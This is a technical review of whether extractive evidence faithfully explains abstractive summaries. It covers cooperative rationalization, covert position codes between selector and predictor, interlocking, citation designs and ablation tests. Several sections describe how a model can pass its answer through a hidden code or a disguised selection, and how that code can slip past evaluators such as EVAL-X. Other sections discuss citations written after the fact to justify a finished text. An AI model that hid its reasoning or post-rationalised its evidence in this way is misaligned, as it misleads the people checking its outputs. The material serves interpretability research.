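In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), Yu, Chang and colleagues imagine a selector that can already tell which of two labels a text should have. It shows the predictor only the first word of the text for one label and only the last word for the other. The predictor can learn to identify the label from the word's position, ignoring the word itself. It will always be right and its rationale very short, but the first word of a review does not explain why the review is negative. Yu and colleagues call this degeneration. In *A Game Theoretic Approach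 to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), Chang, Zhang and colleagues give a similar example in which a comma stands for one label and a full stop for the other.

These examples are imaginary, but Yu and colleagues found a similar case in a trained model. One beer review complained of sediment and compared the drink to swamp water. The model's rationale for the label "negative" consisted of a full stop followed by "looks", and the word "no" twice.

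Zheng and colleagues show how to build such a system deliberately:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on whole texts.
2. Make a selector that runs this classifier and picks the first word of the text if the answer is positive, or the first two words if it is negative.
3. Train a predictor to recover the classifier's answer from the selected words.

The result can be as accurate as the original classifier, and it meets the standard of faithfulness by construction. It is also easy to disguise. The selector could instead pick the three most positive words after a positive answer and the three most negative after a negative one. Readers would find these rationales sensible, although the hidden classifier might have based its answer on something else. One could then train a single network to imitate the classifier and selector together, leaving no separate classifier for an inspector to find.

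Ordinary training can produce such a code without anyone planning it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a method called L2X to recognise handwritten digits from a single selected pixel, and it was right 96% of the time. One pixel cannot show the shape of a 7, but its position can serve as a code for "7". They also prove that the training objective favours such a code under certain conditions, because it penalises longer explanations. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more labels than input features, and every extra feature adds to the penalty, then the best solution selects at most one feature.

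A second proof in the same paper is closer to the ferry case. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts deaths among patients with chest pain. If a patient's level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, doctors should look at cardiac imaging. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can read the troponin level, show the predictor only the appropriate test and leave out troponin, because the choice of test already reveals whether the level was abnormal. With a penalty on length, the selector scores better on the training objective when it leaves troponin out.

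S4 could play the same role as troponin. If the extractor shows S3 only when another sentence, here S4, says that people knew of the fault beforehand, the abstractor can learn to write "known" whenever it receives S3. The word would then come from S4, even though the abstractor never read that sentence. A hard bottleneck had seemed to allow only a guess or a pattern from other news stories.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines the problem through conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes the answer if knowing which features the selector chose helps predict the label, even after accounting for what those features contain. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the work of Jethani and colleagues to cases where the output depends only on whether a feature is positive or negative, and finds that L2X and a related method,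 INVASE, can still leak this information.

### Attempts to remove the signal

Yu and colleagues add a third network, a complement predictor, which predicts the label from the text that the selector left out. They train the selector to make this prediction fail. Showing only the first word of a review is then a bad strategy, because the complement predictor can predict the label from the rest. They prove that a selection scheme is optimal for their training objective if the rationale suffices for the label, the remainder is much less informative, and the rationale is compact.

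But the rationale can contain the relevant words without the predictor using them. Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector could include all the relevant text along with the first word or two that serve as a signal, and the predictor could use only the signal. The additional text would make the signal harder to notice. Complement control would also be awkward for summaries. An extractor would have to select both S2 and S5 to hide the rescue from the complement predictor, so a repetitive document would produce a long extract.

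Chang and colleagues use competition instead. For each label, one selector looks for evidence in texts that have the label, and a rival tries to produce equally convincing evidence from texts that do not. The first selector can't use a comma to signal the label, because the rival can find one too. Their proof that this works assumes that words occur independently within each class, which is far from true of ordinary language. The method also needs opposing labels, and a summary has no obvious opposite.

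A simpler fix is to train the two parts separately, so that no code can develop between them. Jain and colleagues' system, FRESH, first trains a model on whole texts and uses it only to score how important each word is. An extractor turns the scores into rationales, and a new predictor trains on those rationales alone. With 30% of each film review, the predictor achieved an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a model that read everything. With 20% of each sentence in a sentiment dataset, the best version scored 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the full-text model.

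Separate training reduces the signal but does not remove it, judging by an experiment in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also by Jacovi and Goldberg. They trained a network to guess a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words.

| Source of the selections | Film reviews (two labels) | News topics (four labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 |
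| Early jointly trained model | 69.1 | 41.4 |
| FRESH | 54.2 | 35.4 |

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove the predictor used the positions. The pattern could also have a harmless explanation, such as people tending to put their complaints at the end of a review. Still, FRESH gets its importance scores from a model that has already learned to predict the label, so its selections can reflect the label that model predicts.

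Jethani and colleagues proposed a test and a fix. The test uses an evaluator, EVAL-X, that learns to predict labels from randomly chosen parts of the input. Because EVAL-X has never trained with the selector, it should not be able to decode a private code. If it cannot predict the label from a rationale that the original predictor handled easily, the rationale probably contains a code. The fix, REAL-X, trains the selector against a predictor that also learned from random selections.

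The test can miss codes that use words suited to the label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) took a model's predicted labels for film reviews and built rationales from words statistically associated with those labels, without otherwise consulting the model. EVAL-X failed to flag these rationales at any length from 10 to 100 tokens. This method resembles the disguised selector of Zheng and colleagues. The evaluator can predict the label from these words, but that does not show that the system used them to reach its answer.

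### How steady are the selections?

If people could learn how a selector works, they could reject one that sends signals. Zheng and colleagues tested whether this is realistic with two sentiment classifiers trained on single sentences from film reviews. The first gave each word a weight from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted any word with a weight above zero as selected. The second made an all-or-nothing choice for each word. The first selected 24.9% of words and the second 23.1%.

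Zheng and colleagues replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a synonym, for example "story" with "narrative". They used a language model to generate natural-sounding replacements and a dictionary of synonyms to rule out those that might change the meaning. People checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 kept the same sentiment, and that the old rationale was still adequate for all 91. The researchers then looked only at replacements that left the model's prediction unchanged, where one would expect the rationale to stay the same too.

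The rationale changed after 33.5% of replacements in the model with continuous weights and 22.6% in the all-or-nothing model. Most of the changes involved one word. In the all-or-nothing model, 78.3% of them affected the replaced word itself. In the continuous model, only 29.6% did, and the rest affected other words, often five or more words away. Zheng and colleagues found no clear relationship between the replaced word and the words whose selection changed.

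They also showed graduate students who knew about machine learning ten of a model's real selections, then asked them to match rationales with the original and altered versions of 20 sentences. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what they would have got by guessing. Some based their choices on grammar or unusual words, and some admitted to "lots of guessing".

A selector can be unstable without sending signals. A sentence can contain several equally good clues, and a synonym might change which one is selected. But if the students could not predict the selections after ten examples, they would have had little chance of noticing a signal. Selections of whole sentences may be more stable than selections of single words, because one synonym changes a smaller part of what the extractor scores. Zheng and colleagues did not test this, and their models were small even for 2021.

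### When the two parts lock each other in

Joint training can also fail without any hidden signal. The predictor learns only from what the selector shows it, and the selector learns from how well the predictor does. If the selector starts with a poor selection, the predictor adapts to it, and changing the selection then makes the results worse. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this interlocking.

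The paper illustrates it with a text of two sentences, A, the more informative one, and B. The table gives example payoffs, where payoffs closer to zero mean a smaller prediction error.

| | Predictor has specialised in A | Predictor has specialised in B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks A | −1 | −10 |
| Selector picks B | −20 | −2 |

The selector and predictor do best if they both settle on A. But once they have settled on B, neither can improve the payoff by switching alone. If only the selector switches to A, the payoff falls from −2 to −10, because the predictor has not learned to use A. If only the predictor switches, the payoff falls to −20.

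The mathematics behind this is short. Let *π* be the probability that the selector picks A. For a fixed predictor, the average loss is

*π* × (loss on A) + (1 − *π*) × (loss on B)

which is a straight line in *π*. Training fits the predictor to the selector, so the loss that matters at each value of *π* is the lowest that any predictor can achieve there. The lower edge of a set of straight lines is a concave curve, which bulges upwards in the middle. Its low points are therefore at the ends, where the selector always picks A or always picks B, and training can get stuck at the wrong one.

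An explanation from an interlocked system still correctly shows what the predictor read, but it misleads readers who assume that the selected text was the most informative. In the ferry case, an abstractor trained mostly on S2 and S3 might write poor summaries from S4, and the extractor would then learn to avoid S4 however important it was.

Li and colleagues did not test EASE for interlocking. They did find that training the extractor on additional labels made from word overlap barely improved the summaries. If the extractor had been stuck on a poor selection, the additional labels would probably have helped more, so this result counts mildly against severe interlocking. The evidence is weak because those labels can be poor themselves, as the ferry example showed.

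The interlocking paper's repair, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads all the sentences, each weighted by the selector's probability of choosing it. This predictor can learn something from A even when the selector prefers B. Training also pushes the selector to reduce the gap between the two predictors. After training, only the predictor that reads hard selections is used, which preserves the guarantee of exclusion. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) describes the same difficulty as a "chicken and egg" dilemma and trains a small model to follow a more capable model's rationales.

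Using a pretrained language model can make selection worse. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared BERT with a GRU, an older and simpler network, on the parts of beer reviews that describe aroma. In the basic design, BERT's rationales matched human-marked text with an F1 score of 32.0, while a one-layer GRU's scored 41.8. For 30.7% of the test reviews, the BERT system predicted the right label from a rationale that contained at most a fifth of the human-marked words and was at least 40% punctuation and function words, such as articles and prepositions.

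Yuan, Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the way BERT mixes context into every token until the tokens become hard to tell apart. Their method uses the model's earlier layers as the selector and its later layers as the predictor, removes irrelevant tokens along the way, and uses the full text during training to constrain the predictor's answers. They report F1 scores up to 17% higher than earlier methods that used pretrained models. However, BERT dates from 2018, so the comparison shows little about current models.

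These scores also measure agreement with people, which is plausibility. A rationale full of commas is a bad sign, but one full of sensible words could still come from the disguised selector that Zheng and colleagues describe. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) lists further repairs, such as different learning rates for the two parts or a shared encoder. It attributes degeneration to misleading correlations, which, according to its title, can arise "in even clean datasets".

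### From labels to summaries

The experiments on these failures and repairs used classification and similar tasks, such as classifying reviews, news topics and digits or matching questions, and none tested a summariser. There is reason to expect summarisation to behave differently, because a summary is a much longer message than a label.

A simple count, original to this report, gives an estimate of the difference. There are 4,060 ways to choose 3 sentences from 30, so the choice alone can convey at most log₂ 4060, or about 12 bits. A positive or negative label needs only one bit, and a digit needs fewer than four. The average CNN/DailyMail reference summary has 57 tokens, and even if each carried only two bits, the summary would contain 114 bits. Most of its content would therefore have to come from the words of the evidence sentences or from the model's parametric knowledge.

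The limit depends on the length of the document and the extract. Choosing 15 sentences from 30, as EASE might do at its main setting, could convey about 27 bits. Choosing 30 from a meeting transcript of 500 sentences could convey about 160, which is no longer small compared with a summary. An extractor could reach these limits only by using every possible selection equally often, including the many that would leave the abstractor with nothing useful to write from.

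The proof by Jethani and colleagues also assumes a small set of labels and a penalty that grows with every selected feature. But at *π* = 0.5, EASE's sparsity loss does not favour dropping sentences, so it does not reward the extractor for replacing text with a code. EASE also wrote poor summaries from random sentences, which suggests that its abstractor relied mainly on the content of the sentences it was given.

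Twelve bits would still be enough to influence the topic or slant of a summary. S2 and S5 both report the rescue, so the extractor could choose either with almost no change in content. Through joint training, S2 might come to mean "blame the operator" and S5 "keep to the rescue". A reader comparing the summary with its evidence would see a reasonable sentence about the rescue in either case. Nobody has shown that a summariser does this, but a hard bottleneck does not prevent it.

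The extractor can also influence the slant without any code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in its training data. It then passes on "disappointed", which the predictor is likely to treat as negative. The predictor does rely on "disappointed", but the explanation conceals the role of "Iran". They describe this as a hidden prediction that comes before the selection.

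This seems the more realistic danger for summaries, because it does not require the two parts to train together. A large language model prompted to pick the most important sentences reads the whole document first. It might pick S3 because the warning in S4 made the operator look careless, but leave out S4. The abstractor would then use only S2 and S3 to write a summary that blames the operator. The extract would correctly show what the abstractor read, but it would omit S4, the sentence responsible for the slant.

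Jacovi and Goldberg propose to make the hidden prediction explicit through a procedure called predict-select-verify. The predictor first reads the whole text and gives its answer. The selector then looks for a passage that leads the same predictor to the same answer, and the system checks the result. Because the selection happens after the original answer, it cannot influence that answer. Readers learn that the passage is enough to produce the answer, but not that it contains everything the predictor used. Zheng and colleagues object that a model may behave arbitrarily when it receives fragments unlike its training texts. Jacovi and Goldberg had tried to reduce this risk by including randomly selected fragments in the training.

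They tested the procedure only on classification, where it is easy to check whether two answers match. For a summary, someone would have to decide how much rewording to allow. The procedure also gives up the hard bottleneck, since the model reads the whole report before writing its summary. The check would be useful for the word "known", because S2 and S3 should rarely be enough to reproduce it. It would be less useful for the rescue, since S2 and S5 could both pass and the result would not show which one the model had used.

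## What changes when the model can still read the whole document?

An abstractor that reads only the evidence sentences loses their context. If S3 in the ferry report began "Its operator", the abstractor couldn't tell whose operator it meant. This is one reason to let the abstractor read the whole document and point it to the important parts. Chu and colleagues got more complete summaries when they supplied the full abstract. But excluding a sentence from the evidence then no longer guarantees that it played no part in the summary. If S4 was in the prompt, the abstractor may have used it even if the displayed evidence leaves it out.

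### Marking passages inside the source

Slobodkin and colleagues designed their system, "Attribute First, then Generate", to give every sentence of a summary its own short citations. The prompted version has three steps and runs on Gemini Pro, a Google model from December 2023.

1. **Selection.** The model copies out the important passages word for word, about 200 words in total and never more than 900. A passage can be part of a sentence. The program then looks for each passage in the documents and discards any that it cannot find.
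2. **Planning.** The program places a marker before and after each passage in the documents. The model groups the passages into clusters, one for each sentence it will write.
3. **Writing.** The model writes one sentence per call. Only the passages in the current cluster are marked, and the prompt tells the model to cover "all and only" these. The prompt also contains the sentences already written.

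Slobodkin and colleagues describe the last step as choosing the next sentence to maximise

*p*(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ₊₁)

where *s*₁ to *s*ᵢ are the sentences so far and *C*ᵢ₊₁ is the next cluster. If this were everything the model read, each sentence would have a small hard bottleneck of its own, apart from whatever the earlier sentences carried over. But the passages are marked inside the documents, so the formula should also include the surrounding text, *D*:

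*p*(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ₊₁, *D*)

Only the instruction to cover "all and only" the marked passages keeps the rest of *D* out of the summary, and the model can fail to follow it.

The program saves space by cutting each document off after its last marked passage, so *D* is not always the full text. If the system marked S2 and S3 in the ferry report, the program would remove S4 and S5, and "known" could not come from S4. If it marked S3 and S5, S4 would stay in the prompt, unmarked but readable. The unmarked text that can influence a sentence therefore depends on where the marked passages fall. If the input included several articles about the accident, another one might still mention the March warning.

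A second version combines planning and writing in a single call. All the selected passages stay marked, and the model drafts a sentence for each cluster before it produces the final summary. The system then links each final sentence to the passages the model listed in its plan. The model has more freedom in this version, since a sentence can draw on a passage the plan assigned to a different sentence. Slobodkin and colleagues used this version for their human evaluation, so the annotators' ratings are not direct evidence about the version that writes one sentence per call.

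### How well the highlights support the summary

The summarisation test used articles from Multi-News, where each summary covers several reports of the same event, about three on average in this sample. The main baseline, ALCE, has the model cite whole documents as it writes. In the table, support is the percentage of summary sentences that an automatic checker judged to follow from the cited text. The system in the last row looks for evidence after the summary is finished.

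| How the system produced its citations | ROUGE-L | Support | Cited tokens per sentence | Sentences without a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents, while writing (ALCE) | 20.3 | 88.7 | 843.6 | 3.4% |
| Passages first, one sentence per call | 16.7 | 79.5 | 92.7 | 0.0% |
| Passages first, plan and summary in one call | 19.5 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 1.5% |
| Passages matched after writing | 19.0 | 67.8 | 137.7 | 0.7% |

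Human annotators rated the single-call version higher than the checker did. They judged that its highlights fully supported 79.9% of its sentences, compared with 89.3% for ALCE's whole-document citations. Checking took them 22 seconds with the highlights and 47 seconds with whole documents. Agreement between annotators was only fair (a kappa of 0.37, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

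ALCE's test was also easier, because a citation to an entire article covers everything the model could have taken from it, whereas a highlight has to include the right words. Slobodkin and colleagues point out that readers can still turn to the full document when a highlight falls short. That is reasonable for someone checking facts, but it implies that the highlight was not the whole explanation.

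### Where the missing details came from

The annotators found 109 sentences that the highlights did not fully support. About 46 of these (42%) had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the highlight or in the one next to it. Slobodkin and colleagues conclude that the model mostly added details from the surrounding context, but they do not trace the other 63 or so sentences in the same way.

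A separate automatic test gave a similar result. Slobodkin and colleagues extended each highlight to the full sentence containing it and ran the checker again. Support for the single-call version rose slightly, from 72.8 to 75.0. They had also trained a much smaller model, PRIMERA, to do the steps, and its support rose from 64.4 to 80.1. When PRIMERA selected and grouped passages in one step, support rose even more, from 48.9 to 83.9. Part of the improvement may come from the checker, which has to judge highlights that can be ungrammatical fragments, but that probably doesn't explain all of a 35-point rise.

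The model probably did use text outside the passages it highlighted, but this is hard to prove for any particular sentence. In one published example, the cited passage refers to "the president", while the summary names Obama. The name could have come from unmarked text nearby, a passage assigned to another sentence, an earlier sentence of the summary or a different article. Gemini could also easily have supplied it from training, since the context was an American president raising campaign money in a stagnant economy. The summary sentence and its support score would be the same in every case.

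The same problem applies to the sentences that passed the test. News reports of the same event contain many duplicates like S2 and S5, so a highlight can fully support a sentence that the model wrote from another passage.

The share of sentences that relied on their highlights could therefore be higher or lower than 79.9%. Some supported sentences may have come from elsewhere, and some unsupported ones may have relied on their highlights but added a detail or got one wrong.

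Slobodkin and colleagues tested what changed when they removed the earlier sentences of the output from the prompt. Across 113 sentences from summaries and answers, about 30% were more cohesive when the model could see what it had already written. For example, the model could write "Their main concern is their son" when it saw the earlier text, but otherwise it kept reintroducing the actors Idina Menzel and Taye Diggs by their full names. This shows that the sentences depend partly on text that their citations don't include. The paper doesn't report an experiment that removed the highlights or the unmarked text beside them, which would have tested reliance on the source.

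### Producing the summary and evidence side by side

*Multi-doc Hybrid Summarization via Salient Representation Learning* (Xiao, 2023) describes a system that produces a summary together with a list of evidence sentences. Xiao worked at Microsoft, where business customers were asking for evidence with their summaries. The system has about 450 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

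An encoder reads all the documents and gives each sentence *j* a score *z*ⱼ for importance. The system displays the highest-scoring sentences as evidence. It also uses the scores to combine the sentences' internal representations, *h*ⱼ, into one weighted average:

*h* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *h*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

At each word, a learned gate controls how much of this average enters the computation that produces the summary. The abstractor still has access to the full encoded documents, so the average is an extra input and doesn't restrict what the abstractor can use.

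This at least gives the evidence scores a causal route to the summary, but the published examples suggest it is weak. In a summary about a couple killed in a road accident on the way to their wedding, the first evidence sentence scores 0.1461 and the tenth scores 0.1035. The formula therefore gives the first sentence only about 4% more weight than the tenth, and 16% more than a sentence with a score of zero. An average Multi-News input has 84 sentences. If the other 74 all scored zero, the ten displayed sentences would make up about 13% of the average, compared with about 12% for ten sentences chosen at random. The abstractor would receive nearly a plain average of all the input sentences.

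Unlike EASE, the system does not encode the selected sentences afresh, so each *h*ⱼ can also carry information from the rest of the documents.

Xiao trained the scores on pseudo-labels based on a check on names and word overlap with the human-written summary. The evidence is therefore a prediction of what would match a person's summary. The system ranks it for the summary as a whole and doesn't link individual summary sentences to particular source sentences. On Multi-News, the system's ROUGE-1 score was 49.81, almost the same as BART's 49.75. Removing the scoring component and its training loss lowered the average ROUGE score by 4.26%, which shows that learning to score sentences made the model a better summariser. But Xiao never removed the ten sentences beside a summary from the model's input, so these results don't show whether any summary depended on them.

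Xiao checked the evidence against the summaries in a few randomly chosen examples and judged them well aligned. The road accident example is less convincing. Five of the ten evidence sentences report that the couple was on the way to the wedding, and none of the ten mentions the fundraising page, the reopened traffic lane or the comments from a family friend, all of which appear in the summary. The abstractor presumably took these details from the rest of the documents, which it could read.

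The evidence can still be useful. Another summary, about a British hacker facing extradition, states that he would kill himself "in order to be extradited". One of the evidence sentences has the opposite, "in preference to being extradited". A reader comparing the two would catch the mistake. The mistake may even have come from that sentence, though only an experiment could confirm that.

### Asking a model to cite as it summarises

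A large language model can produce citations without special training. In the "Cite" condition of Yuan and Zhang's experiments, GPT-4.1 received the document twice, once as ordinary text and once as a numbered list of sentences. It had to write a summary and, for every summary sentence, give the numbers of one to three supporting source sentences. It also had to explain why each summary sentence was important and rate how strongly the source supported it, from 1 to 5.

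The output format puts the summary before the citations. Language models write from left to right, so if GPT-4.1 followed that order, it wrote the citations after finishing the text they are supposed to explain. The model might have selected certain sentences internally before it started to write, but the citation numbers it wrote later don't prove that. The design is therefore closer to matching source sentences to a finished summary than its single prompt suggests.

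The prompt forbids unsupported content, but the model may still add something from parametric knowledge. Because every summary sentence needs a citation, the format also pushes the model to find a source for whatever it added.

Yuan and Zhang studied the quality of summaries and did not score the citations. By most measures, asking for citations made little difference to the text. With no worked examples in the prompt, the average ROUGE score over eight datasets was 18.97 with citations and 19.24 for a plain request. The average scores on SummaC, an automatic consistency test, were 33.57 and 34.13. On CNN/DailyMail, a second consistency test, AlignScore, gave 11.92 with citations and 83.49 without, although the SummaC scores there hardly differed. The gap looks more like a measurement problem than a real collapse, but there are no human ratings of the summaries with citations to check this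 against.

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, did score the citations, though for question answering, not summaries. Their framework, FullCite, has a model follow each claim with a document number and a word-for-word quotation. They tested it on two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. This order differs usefully from the Cite prompt's, because a quotation comes too late to influence the claim before it but is already in the text when the model writes the next one.

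When Qwen3-8B was only prompted to quote its sources, it scored 12.80 out of 100 for finding the right passage on ASQA, a set of ambiguously worded questions. A stricter version of FullCite raised the score to 55.11 by blocking any word that would break the citation format or depart from the source document. This guarantees that the quotation is genuine, but the restriction doesn't apply to the claim before it, which the model can still write from memory.

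In BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with five documents each, 81.8% of the citations pointed to the first two documents. The models may have relied mainly on those two when answering, or they may equally have used all five and then picked quotations from near the top. Citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and Yeginbergen and colleagues did not remove documents to see whether the answers changed.

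### Matching evidence after the text is written

The simplest way to add evidence is to search for it once the text is complete, as Yeginbergen and colleagues do in one of their baselines, Generate-then-Retrieve. Gemma-3-12B writes an answer, and a search program then splits the answer and the documents into sentences and looks for the closest matches by wording and meaning. In FullCite's "posthoc" mode, despite its name, the model still writes its own quotations, and the program only repairs them by finding the most similar passage in the cited document.

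Generate-then-Retrieve was the best method at finding the right passage on ASQA, scoring 75.07. It did much worse on BioASQ, scoring 16.83, while the best method that cites during writing scored 43.96. ASQA is easier to search, with fewer than two documents per question on average.

Even the good ASQA score isn't evidence that the model relied on the retrieved passages, since the search would return the same passages if the answer had come from parametric knowledge. Yeginbergen and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how well a citation supports its claim, and they measured it with text similarity, ratings from GPT-5.4 and their own ratings of 50 examples. None of these measures depends on how the model produced the claim.

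Slobodkin and colleagues tried matching on actual summaries. Their program turned each summary sentence into questions, searched the articles for four-sentence passages that might answer them, and kept a passage if its answer either agreed with the summary or contradicted it. The automatic checker found support for 67.8% of sentences, less than for either version that chose passages first, even though the cited text was longer. Keeping passages that contradict the summary may have lowered this score, but those passages are the most useful ones for a reader looking for errors.

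Resemblance is also a poor guide when a claim combines information from several places, as "a known steering fault" does. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, measured this difficulty in question answering. On MuSiQue, whose questions require chains of two to four facts, a search by wording found 48.7% of the necessary documents and a search by meaning found 70.4%. Both searches had the advantage of including the correct answer in the query. GPT-5.2, citing documents as it answered, found 87.0% of the necessary documents for the questions it got right.

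Newer models can therefore be good at finding complete support, even when it is spread across several documents. But Buchmann and Gurevych's benchmark requires a model to cite the relevant documents even if it could have answered without them. That makes sense for helping readers verify answers, but it also means that a model can get a full score by post-rationalising.

Buchmann and Gurevych also tried choosing citations from attention weights, which are closer to the writing process than a search by resemblance because they come from the model's own processing of the documents. On two further datasets, this improved on the models' written citations by at least 10% on average, though it worked less well for complex reasoning and short, reworded answers. The experiments still scored citations by whether they led to supporting evidence, so they don't show whether the citations also better identified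 what the model relied on.

### What each design guarantees

The table lists what each design guarantees regardless of how the model behaves. None of the designs below the first row guarantees that the model used the displayed evidence or that it ignored the rest of the document, and the papers describing them did not test either.

| Design | What the abstractor reads | When the system chooses the evidence | Guaranteed by structure |
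|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck (EASE) | Only the evidence sentences | Before writing | Unselected sentences had no direct effect on the summary |
| Marked document (Slobodkin and colleagues) | Marked passages and the text around them, up to the last mark in each document | Before writing | The passages are genuine, and the model had them in its prompt when it wrote |
| Side by side (Xiao) | All the documents, plus an average weighted by the evidence scores | Before writing, for the summary as a whole | The sentences are genuine, and their scores entered the computation |
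| Prompted citation (Yuan and Zhang) | The whole document, with a numbered list of its sentences | After the summary, in the same response | A valid number leads to a genuine source sentence |
| Enforced quotation (Yeginbergen and colleagues) | All the supplied documents | After each claim | The quotation appears word for word in the source |
| Matching after writing | Anything, since the search needs only the finished text | After writing | The passage is genuine, and choosing it did not affect the text |

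## How can one test whether the summary depends on the extracted sentences?

Reliance concerns what a model would have written from a different input, so the direct way to test it is to change the input. For one sentence of a finished summary, a test could go as follows:

1. Record the probability that the model gives the sentence when it reads the whole document.
2. Remove the evidence sentences from the document and record the probability again.
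3. Give the model only the evidence sentences and record the probability a third time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other sentences, to see how much any change of that size would have mattered.
5. Change a fact in an evidence sentence, let the model write a new summary, and see whether the summary follows the change.

In the first four steps, the model scores existing sentences and writes nothing new. When it does write, it gives a probability to every possible next token. The same calculation gives the probability of an existing sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

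### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Steps 2 and 3 give two measures that researchers first used to test explanations of classifiers. If *x* is the document, *E* the evidence sentences and *y* the original summary sentence, then

comprehensiveness = log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x* without *E*)

sufficiency gap = log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *E*)

The model also receives the earlier sentences of the summary each time, which the formulas leave out for brevity.

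Comprehensiveness is high if the summary sentence becomes much less probable without the evidence. The sufficiency gap is close to zero if the evidence alone makes the sentence about as probable as the whole document does. The gap can be negative, because removing distracting text sometimes makes a sentence more probable. If the model relied on the evidence and the evidence leaves out nothing important, comprehensiveness should be high and the sufficiency gap small.

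A difference between logarithms corresponds to a ratio, so a drop of 0.7 in the natural logarithm means that the sentence became about half as probable, and a drop of 3.0 means about a twentieth as probable. Long sentences have more tokens whose probabilities can fall, so anyone comparing sentences of different lengths should divide the drop by the number of tokens.

### When two sentences report the same fact

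Suppose a model reads the whole ferry report and its summary includes the claim "everyone was rescued". The probabilities below are invented. A real sentence would have a much lower probability, but the differences work the same way.

| What the model reads | Probability of "everyone was rescued" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report | 0.60 | – |
| Report without S2 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
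| Report without S5 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Report without S2 and S5 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| S2 alone | 0.57 | 0.05 |

If the system displays S2 as its evidence for the rescue, comprehensiveness is only 0.09, and S5 would score the same. Only removing both sentences shows that the model relied on the report. This lowers the claim's log-probability by 3.0, making the claim 20 times less probable, while the two separate drops add up to only 0.18.

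The sufficiency gap of 0.05 shows that S2 is enough to produce the claim, but S5 might work just as well, and displaying only S2 hides that alternative.

Testing every combination of sentences would reveal all such duplicates, but this is impractical for longer articles. The five-sentence ferry report has 32 subsets, whereas an article of 32 sentences has more than four billion. One shortcut is to look for sentences that repeat the displayed evidence and remove them together with it. Another is to remove sentences at random, many at a time, as ContextCite does.

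### Controls

A drop in probability means little without a comparison. The most basic control removes the document and leaves only the instruction and the earlier part of the summary. If "everyone was rescued" still had a probability of 0.50, the model would need almost nothing from the document to produce it, perhaps because many news stories about stranded ferries end that way. A high sufficiency score for S2 would then not be evidence that the model relied on S2.

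A second control uses random sentences, similar in number and length to the evidence sentences, and averages the results over several draws. Removing any three sentences from a short article may affect the model's output, so removing the evidence should have a larger effect than removing a typical random set. The third control uses the first sentences of the document, because an extractor that picks early sentences could otherwise look better than it is.

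Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, used all three controls on BART. They gave the model a fixed number of source sentences, or removed that number from the article, and measured how well it still predicted the next word of its own summary. If part of the input nearly reproduces the full model's predictions, they call that part sufficient "but perhaps not necessary". The result for S2 alone should be read the same way. Li and colleagues' three-sentence test of EASE had similar controls but did not score the original summary.

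### Changing a fact

Removing S3 can show that the summary depends on the sentence, but not which details came from it. To test one detail, a tester could change "steering fault" to "engine fault" in S3 and generate a new summary. If the new summary mentions an engine fault, the model took that detail from S3. If it still mentions a steering fault, the detail came from somewhere else. If it mentions no fault, the tester learns little and should generate several more summaries.

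Probabilities give a finer measure. Let *x*′ be the edited document and *y*′ the summary sentence with the same fact changed. The effect of the edit is

[log *p*(*y*′ | *x*′) − log *p*(*y* | *x*′)] − [log *p*(*y*′ | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*)]

The first bracket measures how much more likely the model is to write "engine" than "steering" after the edit, and the second measures the same thing before the edit. Subtracting the second removes any general tendency of the model to favour one of the words. A result near zero means that this detail of the summary sentence doesn't depend on the evidence.

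Editing a sentence the system did not extract can show whether the extracted sentences leave out something the summary depends on. If the system extracts S2 and S3, the tester can change S4 to say that inspectors had found nothing wrong in March. If the word "known" then disappears from the summary, the model relied on S4 and the explanation was incomplete. Because any rewording might alter the summary slightly, the tester can also reword S4 without changing its meaning, as a control.

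Duplicates complicate this test too. If the tester changes S2 to report two deaths but leaves S5 alone, the report contradicts itself, and the model might handle the contradiction in a way that reveals little about the original run, so the tester should edit both sentences. Edits to famous facts cause a similar problem because they conflict with what the model learned in training. It is better to edit unfamiliar names, amounts and causes.

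### Testing a system with two parts

In a hard bottleneck, "removing S2" can mean two different things. The tester can take S2 out of the extract and give the rest to the abstractor. Or the tester can delete S2 from the document and run the extractor again, which might then choose a replacement. If *z* is the original extract, *z*′ the new extract after deleting sentence *s* from the document, and *q* the abstractor's probability, the two effects are

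effect on the abstractor = log *q*(*y* | *z*) − log *q*(*y* | *z* without *s*)

effect on the whole system = log *q*(*y* | *z*) − log *q*(*y* | *z*′)

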